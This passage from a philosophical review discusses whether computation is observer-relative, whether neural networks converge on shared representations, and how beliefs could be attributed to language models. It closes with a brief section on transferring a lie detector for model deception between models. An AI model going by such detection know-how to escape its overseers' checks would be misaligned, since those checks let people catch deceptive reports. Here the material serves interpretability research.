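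This test is the most useful of the three in practice, but it does not refute the theorem. The map in the proof covers every possible input, so it would pass any such test. However, nobody could find that map from a limited sample unless the network had some regularity. Success on new inputs is therefore evidence of a real match, but is not part of the definition of a match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest a different response, which they also gave for the circuit that records a relation it never uses. We could accept that a system implements very many algorithms and ask which of them explain what it does. They connect explanation with prediction, generalization and answering questions about what would happen if things were different. The map for the two switches fails this standard. We had to work out the algorithm's prediction before we could decide what (3, 2) stands for, so we could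 not have learned anything new about the network from the map.

This is a sensible policy for researchers who want to understand a network. It is less helpful to a functionalist who believes that having a mind consists in implementing a certain computation, because if computations are too easy to implement, too many systems will have minds. She could say that a mind depends on the computation that best explains a system, but she must then show that the best explanation does not depend on who is asking. Geiger, Harding and Icard see a similar risk for claims about representation. If what an inner state represents depends on the algorithm it takes part in, then a loose standard for implementing algorithms will lead to too many claims about representation.

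### Does computation need an observer?

Alexander Lerchner argued in 2026 that no standard can solve this problem, because computation exists only for an observer. He calls it an "abstraction fallacy" to treat an abstract computational description as a physical process. He argues that physical processes are continuous and contain no symbols until someone, whom he calls the mapmaker, divides them into a finite alphabet. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, report his example of a changing voltage that we could read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock-market prices. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes a conscious mapmaker and so cannot produce consciousness. He allows that a machine might be conscious, but only because of its physical dynamics.

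Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner and trace his idea to earlier writers. They illustrate it with an electronic gate that has two inputs.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

A logic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise, computes AND if 5 volts means "true". If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that a system's computation always depends on an observer's interpretation.

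The example shows that the names "AND" and "OR" depend on a convention, but not that everything about the computation does. However we assign "true" and "false", there is one value that the output takes exactly when both inputs have it. This distinguishes the gate from one whose output is 5 volts when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, which has no such value under any assignment.

Ma and Kanai generalize this reply by separating three choices that Lerchner treats alike:

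- which names to give a system's states,
- where to draw the system's boundary, which variables to use and which interventions to consider, and
- how finely to divide the states of those variables.

Ma and Kanai concede that the names are arbitrary. The boundary, variables and interventions are theoretical choices, which experiments can show to be bad. Ma and Kanai argue that once scientists have made these choices, the system's responses to intervention determine the right level of detail. Unlike a name, a division of states can lead to predictions that fail. This convincingly answers the voltage example. Many descriptions fit a recording of a voltage, but far fewer correctly predict how the circuit will respond to an intervention.

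Suppose a gate with three voltages outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5, 0 volts when both are 0, and 2.5 volts otherwise. If only 5 volts counts as "true", the gate computes AND. If 2.5 volts also counts as "true", it computes OR. The gate's output is correct under either grouping for every pair of input voltages, and both groupings count 5 volts as "true", so the difference is more than a choice of names. Oron Shagrir has used devices of this kind to argue that a system can carry out several computations at once.

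Bishop and Nasuto's conclusion still doesn't follow. The gate computes AND under one grouping and OR under another, but no grouping of its voltages makes it compute "exactly one input is true". The gate therefore limits which computations we can attribute to it, even though our interests determine which of those we mention. Ma and Kanai hope that a mathematical measure will select a single level of detail. One candidate, effective information, is highest at the level where setting the present state tells us most about the next one. They acknowledge that different measures can select different levels, so for now someone still has to choose the measure.

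### Criteria for intrinsic computation

Ma and Kanai's intrinsic computational functionalism holds that if consciousness is computational, it depends on computations that a system carries out because of its own organization. They propose two criteria for such a computation. It must stay the same under any renaming of the system's variables that preserves how they behave, and it must consist of variables that constrain one another, as shown by how they respond to interventions. A strip of two metals that bends when heated meets the first criterion but not the second, because a simple description of its behaviour involves only one variable. Meeting both criteria does not make a system conscious. Ma and Kanai leave it to theories of consciousness to specify which of the computations that meet both criteria matter.

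Kanai and Ma make the position more precise. A system *implements* a computation if some mapping preserves all the transitions, including those for inputs that never occur. It *intrinsically realizes* the computation if the mapping also uses divisions that belong to the system itself. They give five conditions for such a division of physical states into groups:

- Physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to another.
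- Interventions change the groups in systematic ways.
- Renaming the variables makes no difference.
- What distinguishes the groups is their causal role, not what an observer takes them to mean.
- The present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

The rock fails the last condition. Cooling it by a tenth of a degree from 15.3 degrees brings it to 15.2, which counts as amber, but cooling it by the same amount from 15.0 brings it to 14.9, which is in no group. Both groupings of the three-voltage gate meet the conditions, so the conditions rule out arbitrary computations but sometimes leave more than one.

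Kanai and Ma also use their two-cell machine to reply to the unfolding argument, which relies on the fact that networks without feedback can give the same outputs as networks with it. If someone holds y at 1 in the two-cell machine, x is 1 from the next step on. An unfolded version has a separate y for every step, so no single part does what y does, and an experimenter would have to change all of them to get the same result. A table that stores only the outputs has nothing that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that the three systems have different intrinsic structures.

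That conclusion depends on which interventions count. If holding one cell fixed is allowed to correspond to changing a whole row of cells, the unfolded version matches the original much more closely. Kanai and Ma say that the admissible interventions must belong to the system's own physical organization, but they give no general rule for identifying them. Their formal results also cover only systems with a finite number of states and no randomness. They accept that realistic systems can't be expected to match exactly.

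Bishop and Nasuto reject any such account, including Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic one, which identifies a computation by what the parts of a mechanism do. They argue that two different machines can share a computation only if the computation is an abstract type, and that someone has to decide which machines belong to it. The same argument would apply to carburettors. "Carburettor" is an abstract type too, and people decided what to include in it, but a carburettor mixes petrol with air whether or not anyone has classified it. Bishop and Nasuto also object that a correct description of a mechanism doesn't give its states any significance for the system itself. They think only a self-maintaining, metabolizing system has anything at stake. That is a claim about what consciousness requires, and it could be true even if computation does not depend on an observer.

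Bishop's older argument, "Dancing with Pixies", depends more directly on the rock:

- If consciousness depends only on computation, anything that carries out the right computation is conscious.
- Over any limited period, a suitable mapping makes a rock carry out that computation.
- Therefore, if consciousness depends only on computation, rocks are conscious.

Bishop finds the conclusion absurd and so rejects the idea that consciousness depends only on computation. Someone who accepts Chalmers's conditions will reject the second premise instead. To defend that premise, Bishop needs Maudlin's point that what would have happened otherwise cannot affect an experience. That point is therefore more important to the dispute than the mapping.

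The alignment maps in Sutter's theorem are a harder test for the five conditions than the rock, because they correctly predict the effects of interventions. Whether they fail depends again on which interventions count. Suppose an experimenter slightly raises the activation of one ordinary unit. Two hidden states that the map puts in the same group may end up in different groups, because they were grouped for convenience rather than similarity. That would violate the last condition. But if the only admissible interventions are swaps of the re-described coordinates, the map passes. To exclude it, researchers have to require interventions that they can specify without the map, such as changes to single units or to inputs.

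## Do separately trained models arrive at the same structure?

With enough freedom in choosing an alignment map, researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Agreement is more informative when the measure is fixed and the networks were not trained to agree. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola reported this kind of agreement between image models and text models. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in design, training data, purpose and whether they process images or text.

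### What Huh and colleagues measured

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and recorded hidden states at every layer. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and calculated the share whose captions were also among the ten nearest to its own caption in the language model. They averaged this share over all the pictures to get the nearest-neighbour overlap. They did this for every pair of layers, one from each model, and reported the highest overlap. It rose as the language models got better at predicting text. Some of the vision models had been trained to match pictures with captions, while others were trained without captions.

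The trend was clear only for this score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the inputs, not just the closest ones.

### From agreement to truth

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories get closer and closer to the truth. Their reasoning also resembles Worrall's argument about Fresnel and Maxwell, who disagreed about what light is but agreed on its equations. It can be set out as follows:

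- Models with different designs and training represent the same inputs as similar to one another in the same ways.
- The more capable the models are, the more they agree.
- The best explanation is that they are all approximating the structure of one reality.

The last step is the weakest, because the models have more in common than the world they describe. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and almost all are transformers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites research by Li and colleagues that identified overlap in training data and tasks as a cause of similar representations. If most photographs of sheep online show them on grass, every vision model may represent sheep as similar to meadows, but this would reflect how sheep are photographed rather than what sheep are like.

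The comparison with physics also fails because a similarity score compares two models only with each other. Physicists tested Fresnel's theory against the world, and Arago found the bright spot it predicted. Two models can agree perfectly and both be wrong, like two clocks set by the same wrong clock. Landau and Keren therefore distinguish the claim that models converge on the structure of reality from the weaker claim that they converge on the statistical structure behind their data. If models agree because they share training data, that counts against the first claim but is part of what the second predicts.

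In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) tried to find out whether machine-learning researchers usually think of structure as something that networks discover. Culcu classified five papers by whether they treat the parts of a network as things in their own right or only as nodes in a pattern of relations, and by whether they treat structure as found or imposed. For structure treated as found, the scheme also distinguishes empirical patterns from abstract mathematical objects. Three of the papers counted as structural idealist, because they treated structures as useful constructions. One was eliminative, recognizing only structures, and one was non-eliminative, defining objects by their positions in a structure. None was structural realist. But one person did all the coding and chose the papers partly because they were understandable without specialist knowledge. The five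 also did not include Huh's paper, an obvious candidate for structural realism, so the result is weak evidence about the field.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (February 2026) argued that larger models can seem more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

The first is width. If a layer has many units with random activations, every input is about equally far from every other. Two such layers have almost the same table of distances even if their activations are unrelated, so the CKA between them is high. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average CKA after someone has shuffled the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures. For n inputs it is √(pq)/(n − 1), where p and q are the effective dimensions of the two layers,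 which roughly measure how many directions their activations vary in. The average nearest-neighbour overlap after shuffling is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, whatever the width. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, the averages are:

| Effective dimension of both layers | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

The second reason is depth. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, whereas two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The highest of 1,024 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

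To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times and repeat the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They take as a threshold the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. The corrected score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

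They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using Huh's pictures and captions. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation.

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, linear version | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
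| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The 0.86 for CKA is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a correlation measures how consistently something rises, not how steeply. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. For example, if three points lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and the last moves to 30, every point keeps the same nearest neighbour, but two of the three distances grow at least tenfold.

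Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation. They suppose that each object has a small set of attributes, the same for every model, and that a model represents the object roughly as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, with weights and directions that depend on the model. Objects that share many attributes, such as a fox and a wolf, then end up close together in any good model, but the exact distances vary. In their experiments, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, as we would expect if models represent things less accurately after seeing fewer examples. But this result doesn't settle whether the models are learning about the world or about how people write, since more text would improve what they learn about either.

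### Can the correction remove a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that Gröger's correction could itself have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold for the highest score depends mainly on the pair of layers with the largest effective dimensions, and those may not be the layers that match best.

Suppose a small language model's best layer has a CKA of 0.30 with a vision model, and the threshold is 0.10. Its corrected score is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A larger model's best layer reaches 0.36, but another of its layers has such a large effective dimension that the threshold rises to 0.25. Its corrected score is 0.11/0.75, or 0.15. The larger model scores higher than the small one before correction but lower after it, even if its best layer would score no higher by chance than the small model's.

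Shi and colleagues measured the trend within four families of language models by correlating CKA with model size and averaging over vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. When they corrected scores from a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the final one, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that whether models converge globally remains an open question.

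This is a convincing reason not to treat the lost trend as evidence against global convergence, but it is not good evidence *for* it. Shi and colleagues had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. They also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they corrected each pair of layers before looking for the highest score, but it reversed again, to −0.88. The trends, even those in nearest-neighbour overlap, also depend partly on how researchers prepare the activations. Shi and colleagues, like Huh, normally limit extreme activations and then scale every hidden state to the same length. When they skipped the limiting step, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the model reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest-neighbour overlap.

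### Structure and geometry

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) made a different objection. Gröger and colleagues had compared a local score that ignores exact distances with global scores that depend on them. The results might therefore differ because one score is local and the others are global, or because one measures structure (which inputs are linked) and the others measure geometry (how far apart the inputs are).

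To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. For points at 0, 1 and 3, it links 0 to 1 and 1 to 3. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. On the same 204 pairs of models, with Gröger's correction, the score generally rose with model size and had a correlation of 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap.

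They then gave less weight to a shared link the more its length differed between the two models. If D₁ and D₂ are the two lengths, after rescaling, the weight is

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link that is 20% longer in one model has a weight of 0.83 when τ is 1, but only 0.16 when τ is 0.1. With τ at 0.1, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%, and at 0.01 both kept less than 6%. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened, for both local and global scores. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on structure at both scales, and much less on geometry.

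Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but doubt the conclusion about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because swapping in that link would shorten any tree without it. In tests on 136 pairs of models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The remaining links, which join clusters of neighbours, agreed more often than chance in nearly every pair, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size. This is good evidence that models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but it does not yet show that better models share more of it.

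Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision and language models agree on the order of all distances and differ only in how they stretch them. They fitted a straight line to predict one model's squared distances from the other's. Allowing any curve that preserves the order explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference, so the models arrange the inputs differently.

The amount of agreement on neighbours is also small. With ten neighbours and 256 pictures, the typical overlap between vision and language models was 0.091, or about one neighbour in ten. With 16,384 pictures it was 0.0085. Shi and colleagues report that Koepke and colleagues had found a similar drop on larger sets and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to a change of scale. Among 256 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a beach might include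 any seaside scene. Among 16,384, all ten might be beaches, and their order would depend on details that captions leave out. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly stable. This result supports the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues as much as it qualifies it, because a caption and a picture that agree only at a broad scale share only coarse structure.

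### Are untrained models more alike?

In May 2026, Usama and Chang found that 14 trained language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were less similar to each other than versions of the same models with random weights. On 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, the average CKA was 0.612 between the trained models and 0.864 between the random versions. If learning about the world made models similar, training should have increased this score. They concluded that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training makes models less similar.

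Chance could explain part of the CKA result, because these models' layers have more units than there were problems, and the effective dimension may differ between trained and untrained models. It does not explain why the untrained models also shared more of their five nearest neighbours than the trained models did (0.592 against 0.435), since chance would give less than 0.01. Two untrained networks can share neighbours because even random weights tend to turn similar texts into similar activations. The comparison may also depend on the choice of layers, since CKA averaged 0.875 in the trained models' earlier layers, slightly more than the untrained figure.

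Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison between two models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. In the middle layers, CKA fell from about 0.8 before training to about 0.01 after it, while nearest-neighbour overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the difference to a few very large activations in trained models, which can dominate CKA but affect the ranking of neighbours much less. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models and inputs, but Usama and Chang's result clearly isn't a general law about training. Any claim that training makes models more alike needs a comparison with untrained models, using the same inputs and the same score.

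### Similar states, different reasoning?

Usama and Chang also asked whether similar representations go with similar reasoning. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode problems similarly but solve them differently.

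Models were also more alike on the problems that few of them solved, with a CKA of 0.897, than on those that most of them solved, with 0.830. This fits poorly with Huh's hypothesis, which suggests that models should agree most when they get things right. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems, models spread their attention more evenly over the text, which limits how much they can differ. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They explain this by saying that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so models that succeed have to work alike. They admit that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

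The drop in CKA to 0.274 doesn't establish that the models reason differently. The copying and rescaled networks add numbers by the same steps although their geometries differ. Late layers also prepare the next word, and these models split text using different vocabularies, which could change the geometry without changing the reasoning.

Usama and Chang came closer to testing causal role by intervening on the models. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test on problems that most models had solved. They conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. That is plausible, but a model may not need information about whether its answer will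 be right to find the answer, so the result does not show that shared representations generally go unused.

### Moving a state from one model to another

A more direct test is to put one model's state into another and see what happens. Cárdenas Piepereit did this with small language models in August 2026. For each pair of models, a network learned to translate the first model's middle-layer state for a question into the second model's state for the same question. In a test on 20 new questions, a translation counted as correct if it was closer to the second model's own state for that question than to its states for the other 19.

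In the transfer, the second model received only the prompt "Answer:", and the translated state replaced its own middle-layer state at the end of the prompt. The model then generated up to 25 words or parts of words. The transfer counted as a success if the second model's representation of this text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. The control repeated the transfer with the translated state of an unrelated question.

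| From | To | Correct translations | Successful transfers | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 | Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

A translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, which has a different kind of architecture, did no better than the 5% accuracy expected from guessing, so Cárdenas Piepereit left it out of the transfer test.

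States that matched about equally well in the translation test therefore had very different effects. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture, and that similar representations don't reliably predict whether it will work. The second conclusion is better supported, because the models also differed in other ways and the experiment did not identify which difference mattered. Mistral-7B is larger than Phi-3-mini, and the version used had not been trained to follow instructions, while Phi-3-mini had. None of the runs inserted Mistral-7B's own state for a question, so we don't know whether any state placed there would have had the desired effect.

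The one positive result is also modest, with 7 successes in 30 trials that used only ten questions, three times each. After correction for testing three pairs, the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. AI agents wrote the code, ran the analyses and drafted the paper under the direction of its one human author, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

Even the successful transfers usually failed to produce the right answer. The state for "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3-mini to write about the area of a triangle, and the state for a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about animals' legs. The state may have kept its causal role if we describe that role coarsely, because it steered the second model towards a related subject, but not if the description is fine enough to include the answer. Cárdenas Piepereit describes this as transferring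 a vehicle without its content.

### What do the matching states represent?

In July 2026, Landau and Keren argued that even perfect convergence would not establish what the models represent. They rely on Fodor's disjunction problem. If someone sees a fox at dusk and thinks "dog", something has to make that thought a mistake about dogs rather than a correct thought about dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk. A similarity score cannot explain this, because two models that make the same mistake will match just as well as two that do not. A colour network connected to a microphone is a more extreme case, since its states match those of the original exactly but respond to sounds.

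Landau and Keren look for an answer in teleosemantics, a group of theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. In Ruth Millikan's version, functions come from evolution, which is a problem for both language models and Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person formed by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has the person's inner organization but no history, so on Millikan's theory its states represent nothing. Shea allows functions to come from learning as well. On his view, Swampman's states would begin to represent things once it learned from its successes and failures, and a trained network's states can represent things for the same reason.

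This criticism works against the strong reading of Huh's hypothesis, that models recover the structure of reality. It is much weaker against the claim that models converge on a shared statistical structure, which can be true whatever their states represent. Landau and Keren may also underrate the evidence from pictures and captions. If a vision model and a language model group the same items together, both are probably responding to something that a picture and its caption have in common. That rules out many candidates for what their states represent, such as the pattern of light on a camera sensor, but leaves several. For example, if nearly every picture of a surfboard also shows the sea, a state that tracks surfboards will have almost the same neighbours as a state that tracks the sea.

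Landau and Keren recommend choosing between the remaining candidates by studying what the later parts of a model do with a state, and how this contributes to success or failure at a task. A researcher could show the vision model a surfboard in a garage, or change the state directly and see which of the model's answers change, those about surfboards or those about the sea.

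## When can two AI systems be said to share a belief?

Suppose two language models both answer "no" when a user asks whether she can drive across the town bridge. Both may believe that the bridge is closed, or one may answer "no" to most questions that begin with "Can I". Matching answers don't show that the models share a belief, and neither does a high similarity score. A researcher has to find a state in each model that represents the bridge as closed, then check whether that state does what a belief does.

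### Information, use and error

Researchers often look for such a state by training a probe to read it from a model's activations. A successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) mentions the standard example that smoke carries information about fire, but smoke has no beliefs. A network can also record information that its later layers never use, like the circuit that recorded whether the first pair of objects matched.

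Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that a layer's activations represent a property:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The network uses this information to perform a task.
- The activations can be wrong about the property in a particular case.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition. An invented example shows how to test them. A model reads statements, half of them true, and one direction in a middle layer separates the true ones from the false ones. A statement's score is its position along that direction. "Paris is in France" scores 2, and "Paris is in Italy" scores −2. A probe converts a score of 2 into a 98% probability that the statement is true, 0 into 50%, and −2 into 2%.

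The first condition requires a probe that succeeds on new statements. Without the activations, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a statement is true. If the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about truth.

To test the second condition, an experimenter sets every score to 0. For "Paris is in France", this raises the probe's uncertainty from 0.14 bits to 1 bit. If the model then gets worse at judging statements, it was using the information. Harding adds two requirements. First, the change must remove the information for every probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, because those layers may not read truth the way this probe does. Which probes are plausible is still an open problem. Second, the change must leave other information intact. If it also erases whether a sentence contains "not", worse answers are not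 evidence that the model was using information about truth.

The third condition separates error from ignorance. Suppose "Sydney is the capital of Australia" scores 2, and the model labels it true. If changing the score to −2 makes the model label it false, the original state misrepresented the statement. A model whose activations contained no information about truth would not misrepresent anything.

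But perhaps the direction tracks what people commonly say, in which case a score of 2 for Sydney is correct. To apply Harding's requirement about other information, an experimenter can remove the information about truth while preserving the information about popularity, and see whether the answers still get worse. This works only if the test includes enough popular falsehoods and unpopular truths to distinguish truth from popularity.

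The result also depends on how the experimenter measures success. Suppose a model detects the truth perfectly and always states the opposite. Its accuracy is 0%, and removing the information about truth would raise it to about 50%. If the task is to answer correctly, Harding's test implies that the model wasn't using the information. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar point about a map of Toronto. Someone who always holds the map the wrong way round reliably gets lost, but is still using it. Yetman therefore requires that a representation enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists when conditions change slightly, whether or not it succeeds. This standard is better for studying lies, because a liar has to use information about the truth to avoid stating it.

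### What makes a representation a belief?

A state that meets Harding's conditions might still do only one job, such as answering true-or-false questions. A functionalist would look for more of the causal role that beliefs have in people. For a state that represents the bridge as closed, this would include three kinds of link:

- **Evidence.** A police notice or a photograph of barriers produces the state, and news that the bridge has reopened removes it.
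- **Use across tasks.** The state affects the routes the model plans, its answers about buses, and its prediction of traffic in the tunnel.
- **Combination with goals.** If the user wants to reach the hospital, the model recommends the tunnel. If she wants to photograph a bridge without cars, the same state leads it to recommend the bridge.

The third kind of link distinguishes the belief that the bridge is closed from a tendency to avoid the bridge. A state can lack one of these links and still count as a belief, since people also fail to draw obvious conclusions from what they believe. But a state with only one of the links has little in common with a belief.

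One well-known experiment produced a state with part of this role. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Meng and colleagues located the layer of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then retrained it to produce "Rome". The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would normally give both responses.

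### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to identify a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings, a project he calls propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that the bridge is closed or wanting it to be closed. Finding the concepts that are active in a model isn't enough, because a model that represents loans being denied to some group may believe that this happens or may have it as a goal.

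David Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's most important attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis asked a similar question in 1974: how could someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl work out what Karl believed and wanted? For people this is only a thought experiment, but researchers can inspect every weight and activation of a neural network.

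Researchers need a theory of content to infer a system's attitudes from its activations. Such a theory specifies what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers groups the main theories by two principles, one based on information and the other on use. Under the first, a state represents what it carries information about. Under the second, what it represents depends on the behaviour and further processing it leads to. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use alone often leaves several interpretations open. He therefore favours combining them. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise connect a state's content to both its causes and its effects.

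Current methods supply only parts of a thought log. Probes can detect a proposition, but someone has to choose it in advance and know when it is true. Feng and colleagues (2024) reduced the first limitation by training one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could show that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a layer using millions of mostly inactive units, can find concepts that nobody chose in advance, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but they don't show how these concepts combine into propositions. Models that reason in writing produce whole sentences, but these can misstate how the model reached its answer. In 2025 Chalmers saw no obvious way to extend probing from beliefs to goals, which is a serious gap for a functionalist, since beliefs affect action only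 together with goals.

Beliefs can also be inactive. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a network would store such beliefs in its weights, and that activations would hold only those in use. Two models could therefore share a belief even if a recording of their activations showed no sign of it.

### Do language models have states like this?

Yetman describes a debate between optimists, who credit language models with cognitive abilities because they succeed at cognitive tasks, and pessimists, some of whom think the models do little more than look up memorized patterns with some randomness. Yetman argues that representations drive some of the models' behaviour, but takes no position on whether those representations are beliefs.

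Some of the best evidence comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black piece registered as white, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. A table of memorized games has no entry for a single square that could be changed to produce this effect. The network therefore seems to represent the board, but the experiment tested only one use of that representation, choosing moves, so it is weak evidence of belief.

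Goldstein and Levinstein argue that if representing the world means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from doing so. Critics have asked for more than carrying information. Chalmers cites Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that people should not describe the language models of the time as having beliefs or knowledge. He also cites Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Bender and Koller's argument concerns wide roles, the links between inner states and things in the world, and it is weaker against a model that also receives photographs or acts on its surroundings.

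Chalmers replies to sceptics by speaking of *generalized* attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This lets researchers continue without settling whether models have minds, but it also lowers the standard for sharing an attitude. Two thermostats set to 20 degrees share a generalized goal, but we learn little about belief from that.

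### A test for two models

Suppose two route-planning models encode whether a bridge is closed in different ways. Model A uses one unit, which is 1 when the bridge is closed and 0 when it is open. Model B uses two units, whose activations are (3, 1) for closed and (1, 3) for open. A researcher can test whether the models share the belief that the bridge is closed by comparing the causes and effects of these internal states.

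| What has to match | Test | What current methods can check |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Give both models evidence that the bridge is closed, then evidence that it has reopened | Probes can check this for propositions chosen in advance |
| Effects under intervention | Set A's unit to 1 and B's units to (3, 1) without giving any evidence, and compare routes, answers and inferences under several goals | Interventions can check this for a limited list of tasks, with the goals stated in the prompt |
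| Behaviour in new cases | Repeat both tests with evidence, tasks and goals that played no part in finding the states | Researchers can check samples, but not every case |

The two models can share a belief without responding identically. If only B has information about a ferry, they may recommend different routes although both treat the bridge as closed. As with human beliefs, the researcher has to decide which links count. She also has to check that both models' beliefs are about the same bridge, which depends on where their information comes from.

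The form of the encoding matters only for finding the state and changing it without affecting anything else. B's two activations add up to 4 whether the bridge is open or closed, but their sum might vary with something else, such as the time of day. The experimenter should therefore change the difference between the activations and keep their sum the same.

### Could a lie detector move from one model to another?

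A lie detector for language models would compare what a model asserts with a state that shows what it believes. Suppose researchers have a detector that works on model A and outputs "closed" whenever the unit is above 0.5. Applied directly to B's first unit, it would always output "closed", because that unit is either 3 or 1. To use the detector on B, researchers must first translate B's activations, b₁ and b₂. The formula (b₁ − b₂ + 2)/4 does this, giving 1 for closed and 0 for open.

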